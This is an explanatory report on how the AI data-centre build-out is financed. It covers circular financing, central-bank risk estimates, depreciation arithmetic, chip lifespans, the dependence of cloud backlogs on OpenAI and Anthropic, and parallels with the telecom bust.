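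Lenders' total exposure is harder to measure because it includes private credit deals. The Fed estimated that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing had passed $1.1 trillion by October. Barr thought the uncertainty about the total could make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which funds hold the bad loans may sell their holdings in all of the funds.

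European banks seem less exposed. In the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that a fall in AI-related assets would not materially affect euro area banks. He warned that they could still suffer through their close links with investment funds and other non-banks.

### Circular financing

The companies in the chain sometimes also finance one another. In circular financing, a company gives money or credit to a customer, which uses it to buy the company's products.

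Suppose a chip maker buys $5 billion of shares in an AI start-up, and the start-up spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chips cost $2 billion to make, so the chip maker reports $5 billion of sales and a $3 billion profit. But its cash has fallen by $2 billion, because it got back the $5 billion it paid for the shares but spent $2 billion making the chips. If the start-up finds paying customers, the deal may be very profitable for both companies. If the start-up fails and the shares become worthless, the chip maker's $3 billion profit becomes a $2 billion loss.

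The chip maker may take on a further risk by helping the start-up borrow. According to the Fed, makers of AI chips guarantee the chips' future value so that customers can borrow to buy them. The Fed also noted that these arrangements often come with investments in the customers' shares, as 第一财经 reported. In a slump, the chip maker could lose sales and have to write down its shares in customers and pay on its guarantees at the same time.

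Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio creates a similar connection. OpenAI will rent the campus, and Nvidia must pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay what it owes. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia could lose business from a large user of its chips and also owe part of OpenAI's rent. Nvidia would probably owe less than the full $105 billion, because it takes on the guarantee gradually as the leases begin and the guarantee shrinks over 20 years.

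Companies have long lent money to customers, which can be sensible when the customer has good prospects but little cash. To outsiders, however, sales a supplier has financed look the same as sales to customers spending their own money. Vujčić wrote that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge. It also affects forecasts of capital spending, since a firm may build data centres in response to orders that depend partly on its own investment in the customer.

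It can also be hard to tell who would bear a loss. EconoTimes, reporting on the Bank of England's findings, noted that the same company can finance a project, supply it with equipment and buy its services. If the project fails, that company could lose money in each role, and the losses would appear in different parts of its accounts.

### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

Two weeks after the Fed published its figures, the Bank of England put hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at just over $4 trillion. The OECD's $4.1 trillion is an estimate of investment by 2030, and its similarity to the Bank's figure is a coincidence.

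| | OECD | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $4.1 trillion | Over $3 trillion | Just over $4 trillion |
| What it measures | Capex that analysts expect from 2026 to 2030 | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities |
| Includes recorded debt | No | No | Yes |
| Firms | Nine | Seven | Six |

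The Bank's six firms include SpaceX but not Nvidia or Broadcom, according to Faisal. The Fed's seven firms have at least $3.8 trillion in recorded debt and other obligations combined, so the two central banks' totals are broadly consistent, although they cover different companies.

The Bank's total and the OECD's partly overlap. If Amazon sells $5 billion of bonds in 2026 and builds a data centre with the money, the bonds are in the Bank's total and the building is in the OECD's. If Microsoft pays for a data centre from its own cash, only the OECD's total includes it. Rent on an ordinary lease is only in the Bank's total. The Bank's total therefore doesn't confirm the OECD's, and adding the two would count some investment twice.

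The Bank thought the firms' commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, according to Morningstar. The Bank also found that off-balance-sheet arrangements make it harder to judge whether the firms could meet their future obligations.

### Growing worry, and a resilient banking system

Two Federal Reserve officials had raised similar concerns a year earlier. In November 2025 vice chair Philip Jefferson said that more borrowing for AI could lead to larger losses if sentiment changed, and that he would watch the trend closely. Governor Lisa Cook did not regard private credit as a danger in itself, but worried about off-balance-sheet financing and links to heavily indebted financial firms. Treasury Today reported both comments.

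In autumn 2025, 30% of the market contacts surveyed by the Fed named AI as a possible shock to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). A year later, 87% named AI, and 52% named the next most common answer, a broad fall in the price of risky assets.

These percentages come from a very small survey, in which the number of people who named AI rose from 10 out of 20 in spring 2026 to 20 out of 23 in autumn. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that respondents mentioned cyberattacks and disappointing AI earnings as well as complex financing. The survey is good evidence that professionals had become more worried about AI, but not that 87% of them expected its financing to cause a crisis.

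The Fed nevertheless described the American banking system as sound and resilient. The Bank of England reached a similar conclusion about the British financial system in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), even though it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The ECB thought euro area banks were in a strong position to absorb losses.

These findings mostly concern banks, so they are compatible with the warnings. American banks' capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs losses, was close to a historical high, but much of the riskiest AI debt belongs to insurers and funds. The Fed was less comfortable about that part of the system, finding that hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since records began in 2013 and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it.

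Banks also still had large losses on fixed-rate assets, which had fallen in value as interest rates rose. If AI borrowing helped push long-term rates higher, it could therefore hurt even banks that had not lent to data centres.

The market falls of November 2026 did little damage outside technology shares, which supports the central banks' view. But no large AI borrower had failed, so the episode was a weak test of the guarantees and leases. The Bank of England thought a more severe shock could force international investors to sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares.

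### What supervisors plan to do

The Fed already examines large banks' exposures in its annual stress test to estimate whether they could keep lending through a severe recession. In November its chair, Kevin Warsh, said that staff had also started to model several futures for AI, from an economic boom to a disappointment. These scenarios could help the Fed estimate how losses would spread, if it can find out who holds the debt.

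Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reported that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee would keep its 13% capital benchmark for major banks but planned to lower some minimum requirements. Under the benchmark, a bank with £100 billion of risk-adjusted assets should have about £13 billion of capital. The changes could let British banks lend another £175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026).

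The Bank relaxed bank rules in the same week that it warned about AI debt. It reasoned that British banks had proved resilient and that the changes would support growth. However, some of the extra lending could go to the funds and developers it was worried about.

The ECB wanted stronger rules for investment funds and other non-banks. It called for a "macroprudential" approach, which protects the financial system as a whole as well as each firm. Its main aim was to ensure investors could still trade in a crisis.

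All these measures apply to banks and other financial firms. Central banks do not supervise Amazon or Nvidia and cannot limit how many leases or guarantees those companies sign. They can only try to ensure that the lenders could survive if the technology firms failed to meet those obligations.

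## Late 2026: whether the investment will earn enough to repay lenders

Lenders can get all their money back from a company whose AI investment was a mistake. Suppose a firm borrows $10 billion at 6% to build a data centre that earns $300 million a year after running costs. That doesn't cover the $600 million of annual interest, so the data centre was a bad investment for shareholders. But if the firm also makes $50 billion a year from selling software, it can easily pay the lenders from that.

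Brian Judge made a similar distinction in an opinion article on interest.co.nz. He argued that people confuse the question of whether data centres will bring in enough cash to repay creditors on time with two others, whether AI is a bubble and whether it will transform the economy. Railways transformed the American economy, yet the railway boom ended in the financial panic of 1873.

Judge's forecast that AI data centre debt will pass mortgage debt by the end of the decade is less convincing. American households owe roughly $13 trillion on their mortgages, more than three times the $4.1 trillion of debt that JPMorgan expected the whole AI build-out to need.

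### Why the answer differs between borrowers

Lenders often judge a company by the ratio of its debt to its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and by its interest cover, the ratio of those earnings to its yearly interest bill. The table shows both ratios for three invented borrowers, before and after a slump in AI. The first resembles Microsoft, the second resembles a more indebted firm such as Oracle, and the third is a developer that has borrowed 85% of the cost of a $10 billion data centre.

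| | Strong firm | Indebted firm | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $100 billion | $125 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Yearly interest | $6 billion | $7.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Earnings before the slump | $250 billion | $35 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Debt relative to earnings | 0.4 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Interest cover | 42 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Earnings after the slump | $190 billion | $15 billion | $0.43 billion |
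| Debt relative to earnings | 0.5 | 8.3 | 20 |
| Interest cover | 32 | 2 | 0.7 |

The strong firm loses the most money in the slump, but its lenders would barely be affected. The indebted firm can still pay its interest, but it has only $7.5 billion left for taxes, new equipment and debt repayments, so it would probably need new loans when investors were least willing to lend. The developer can't pay its interest.

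Microsoft is well placed to repay its lenders. It made an operating profit of $45.9 billion from July to September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1* results, and gave shareholders $10.2 billion in dividends and buybacks. It could stop paying shareholders long before it missed a bond payment. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the company's finance chief expected free cash flow to stay positive throughout the fiscal year to June 2027.

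Oracle has a much smaller business to support its debt, so it needs its AI contracts to be profitable. A data centre developer usually depends on one tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh pointed out that hyperscalers own some data centres and lease others, so in a slump they may move their work out of the leased ones. Investors seem to have noticed that data centre owners are riskier than ordinary landlords. Shares in listed data centre owners used to move about half as much as the stock market, but now move about as much as the market does.

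A profitable older business protects lenders only if AI doesn't damage it. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, thought the cloud unit had performed well but "the problem is everything else", including fears that AI was taking customers from search. But search revenue was still growing, and Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion, so its lenders have little to fear yet.

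Brill cited projections that the hyperscalers' earnings before interest, tax and depreciation would grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling over the period. If that happened, the firms could double their debts without owing more relative to their earnings. He still saw building ahead of demand as the main risk to lenders.

### What the investment would cost in 2030

To estimate roughly how much the firms would have to earn, we can assume that they spend the OECD's average of $820 billion every year from 2026 to 2030, with three quarters ($615 billion) spent on hardware and the rest ($205 billion) on buildings.

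The firms record these costs gradually, as depreciation. If hardware lasts six years, each year's purchases add $102.5 billion to annual depreciation, so five years of purchases would add about $513 billion in 2030. Buildings that last twenty years would add another $51 billion, bringing that year's depreciation to about $564 billion.

If hardware lasts only three years, each year's purchases add $205 billion to yearly costs. By 2030, the firms will have written off the hardware they bought in 2026 and 2027, so only three years of purchases add to costs that year. Depreciation rises to about $666 billion.

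The firms also have to pay interest and running costs. If $1 trillion of the bonds they sell is new debt at about 6.1%, they would pay $61 billion a year in interest. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $4.1 trillion would build about 100 gigawatts of data centres. Electricity to run them around the clock would cost about $60 billion a year at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the table includes another $40 billion for staff and maintenance. In the table, running costs are assumed to fall by 40% if two of the five years' hardware is out of use.

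| Cost in 2030 | Hardware lasts six years | Hardware lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of hardware | $513 billion | $615 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings | $51 billion | $51 billion |
| Running costs | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| Interest | $61 billion | $61 billion |
| Total | $725 billion | $787 billion |

A three-year hardware life is much worse for the firms than a six-year life, even though the two totals are similar, because less hardware is left to earn the money. Each dollar originally spent on hardware still working in 2030 has to bring in about 43 cents that year if hardware lasts three years, compared with about 24 cents if it lasts six.

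All these splits are assumptions. Hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost in Van Nieuwerburgh's example, and some of the $4.1 trillion will pay for warehouses and offices. The calculation leaves out research, sales staff, rent on leased data centres and everything the firms bought before 2026.

Shareholders want a profit, so revenue would have to more than cover these costs. If the assets last six years, the firms would still have about $2.4 trillion of them to write off at the end of 2030. A 10% return on that amount before tax would be about $240 billion, including the interest paid to lenders. To earn that return, the firms would need about $905 billion of revenue from the new assets.

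The firms need much less to repay lenders than to satisfy shareholders, because depreciation takes no cash out of a firm that has already paid for its assets. If the firms stopped building in 2030 and repaid the $1 trillion of debt over ten years, they would need about $260 billion a year for running costs, interest and repayments, less than a third of what shareholders would want. But the newest chips would wear out by 2036 and the repayments would continue until 2040, so the firms would eventually need to buy new hardware or repay the debt from their other businesses.

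### How long the chips will last

Most estimates of chip life, including Moody's four to six years and McKinsey's four, fall between the two assumptions in the table. Valor plans to repay the lenders for xAI's chips within five years, which suggests the lenders didn't want to depend on the chips for longer.

A chip can lose most of its value while it still works. Suppose an owner rents out a chip for $6,000 a year and spends $1,000 of that on electricity and upkeep, leaving $5,000. If a rival then offers the same computing power on newer chips for $3,000, the owner has to match that price and is left with $2,000. The old chip is still worth running, but the owner may never recover its purchase price.

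Van Nieuwerburgh compared loans backed by chips with loans backed by aircraft, which also earn rent for their owners. He thought chips were worse collateral because they have shorter useful lives and their value depends on how AI models develop. Data center buildings may also become outdated quickly, because newer chips often need more power and cooling than an older site can supply.

A shortage of computing power, by contrast, keeps old chips valuable, because customers who can't get enough new chips will keep paying for old ones. Evidence from 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how long chips will stay valuable once supply catches up. A company's estimate of how long its chips will last also affects its current profits, since expecting six years rather than three lowers the costs it reports today.

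### What cloud customers are paying

The cloud businesses are growing quickly and making large profits. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at AWS rose 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, with an operating profit of $17.8 billion. Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled, to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew 48%.

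AWS and Google Cloud together sold about $29 billion more in the quarter than a year earlier, and their operating profit rose by $14 billion. Over a full year, that would be about $114 billion of extra sales and $56 billion of extra profit. Amazon and Alphabet's capital expenditure was roughly $220 billion in 2025, so the extra profit would equal about a quarter of it, which is an excellent return if it lasts. The comparison is rough because some of the spending went on warehouses and Google's own products, and some of the growth came from data centres built in other years.

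The two companies are spending nearly twice as much in 2026, so sales have to keep growing quickly. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, forecast growth of over 40% a year for AWS, which would raise its sales from the current rate of $184 billion a year to about $360 billion by late 2028.

Amazon accounts for about 28% of the capex that the five American builders planned for 2026. To earn the same share of the $905 billion, AWS would need about $250 billion of additional yearly sales by 2030. On Jassy's forecast, it would have about $177 billion of that by 2028 and could reach the target by growing about 10% a year over the next two years. If Amazon spent $300 billion a year instead of its share of the OECD's total, AWS would have to grow about 19% a year.

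The investment could plausibly pay off for Amazon if Jassy is right about the next two years, though he has a strong interest in giving a high forecast. Meta is harder to judge because any return would have to come mainly through its advertising sales.

### How much of the backlog depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

Signed contracts seem to support the optimistic forecasts. Microsoft reported a backlog of $677 billion, up 73% in a year. Oracle's was $664 billion, according to *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026), and 华尔街见闻 put Amazon's at $578 billion.

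Two customers account for most of the AI computing power sold under signed contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted these contracts and found that OpenAI had agreed to buy $730 billion of computing power and Anthropic $672 billion. The next-largest buyer, Microsoft, had agreed to buy $71 billion.

| Supplier | Backlog | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Rough share |
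|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | about $295 billion | 44% |
| Oracle | $664 billion | about $300 billion | 45% |
| Amazon | $578 billion | $248 billion | 43% |

The shares are approximate. AIStockWire counted contracts at face value, even when that value was an upper limit, and the suppliers may already have delivered part of what they sold. The three companies also depend on these customers to different degrees. All of Oracle's $300 billion comes from OpenAI, while Microsoft could lose both customers and still have its software business.

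A smaller supplier can be even more exposed. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Oracle's commitments at 9.9 times its yearly revenue and those of Nscale, a young data centre company, at 3,133 times. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) gives CoreWeave's backlog as $132.5 billion. The accounting version of that figure, $132.3 billion, includes $10 billion of deferred revenue, money a company receives before it provides the service. Nearly all the rest depends on future payments.

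OpenAI's revenue is small compared with its spending commitments. In October the Financial Times reported that its revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year, while investors had expected about $70 billion. Spread over ten years, its $730 billion of contracts would cost $73 billion a year, about one and a half times its current revenue, excluding staff costs.

The gap between $50 billion and $70 billion came from a difference in accounting rather than lost business, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies make on its behalf and OpenAI does not, so investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to compare the two. Even so, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%. Other news may have contributed, but the falls are consistent with investors seeing both companies as dependent on OpenAI.

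Anthropic's finances are easier to examine because it published them before its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that the company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He also noted that its growth had slowed in the third quarter, but he expected it to recover.

Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computers. Its cash would cover almost half of the total. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so it has time to earn the rest, but late data centres bring in no money for their owners.

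AIStockWire classified $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Anthropic can still end its contracts with the three cloud companies if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach. Public documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts. The legal terms may matter less than they seem to, because a customer that has run out of money can't pay even if its contract is non-cancelable.

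Adding the AI laboratories' sales to the cloud companies' sales would count much of the same money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $10 million and Anthropic pays Amazon $6 million of it for computing, the two companies' sales total $16 million, but customers outside the industry have spent only $10 million. If Anthropic instead pays Amazon with money from investors, Amazon's revenue is the same, but no customer outside the industry has yet paid for the computing.

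### Whether demand will keep growing

Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If capacity sells as soon as it is ready, the firms are losing sales by building too slowly. Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, thought Alphabet's difficulty was finding the money to build, not finding customers.

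Sceptics reply that today's shortage doesn't prove there will be enough demand in 2030. The firms will have built far more by then, and some of today's customers are spending investors' money. A shortage also encourages customers to reserve more than they need.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expected better models to bring in new revenue. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can do more valuable work than a chatbot, and he expected "spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver". The number of customers paying for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by use grew more than 75% in a quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). This is better evidence than the backlog, since most of these customers are presumably ordinary businesses spending their own money. But without a starting figure, the percentage doesn't show whether the sums are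 large enough to matter.

Even if agents are very useful, competition may pass most of the benefit to customers. Jassy himself expected that six to eight models could handle at least 95% of work within two to three years (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). With that many good choices, customers can insist on low prices. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments are fixed, so weaker demand could quickly reduce its profit margins (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

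Judging by Amazon's figures, prices may be falling. The amount of text and other data that models processed through its Bedrock service grew almost 17-fold in a year, while spending on Bedrock by the 500 largest American companies grew almost sevenfold. If other customers' spending grew at the same rate, the average price fell by nearly 60%. That is a rough estimate, because some of those customers may have increased their spending faster or switched to cheaper models.

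Lower prices aren't necessarily bad for the firms. Total spending still grew sevenfold among those large customers, and Amazon's costs fall when its chips become more efficient. Amazon also sells many companies' models, so it can profit whichever sells best. Price competition is more dangerous for a laboratory with fixed commitments, and therefore for Oracle and the developers who built data centres for it.

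### The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s

Telecommunications companies also expected demand to grow very quickly. They were right about the internet in the long run, but they built too much too soon, and many North American operators could not repay their debts after the boom ended in 2001.

The telecom boom relied heavily on outside money. New operators sold shares and high-yield bonds and took out bank loans before they had many customers. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also lent operators money to buy more equipment. The network company Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

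Shareholders in both companies lost everything, and bondholders recovered only part of their money. The equipment makers lost sales and wrote off loans to customers at the same time. Internet users benefited because later owners bought the networks cheaply and could charge less for access.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are much stronger financially than these borrowers were. They had large profits before the AI boom and still have low debts relative to their earnings. Alphabet also raised $84.8 billion by selling shares instead of borrowing, according to Gerut. A fall in demand for AI on the scale of the telecom crash would hurt their shareholders badly, but they could probably still repay their bonds.

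The comparison fits developers and specialist firms such as CoreWeave much better, and to a lesser extent Oracle. These companies have borrowed heavily to serve a few customers whose ability to pay depends on rapid growth. Chip makers that invest in their customers or guarantee their debts are repeating part of what Lucent and Nortel did.

AI capacity is more heavily used today than many of the new telecom networks were, which favours the lenders. But Van Nieuwerburgh projected that the AI build-out would be larger, averaging about 2.8% of American GDP from 2025 to 2032, compared with 0.8% for telecommunications from 1996 to 2003 and 2.4% for the railways from 1865 to 1890. His projection assumes that developers complete all the capacity they have planned, which shortages of power or chips may prevent.

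Fibre-optic cable also lasts for decades, so a network that was useless in 2002 could still be valuable in 2012. A lender who took over a failed AI data centre couldn't wait that long, because the chips would be obsolete within a few years.
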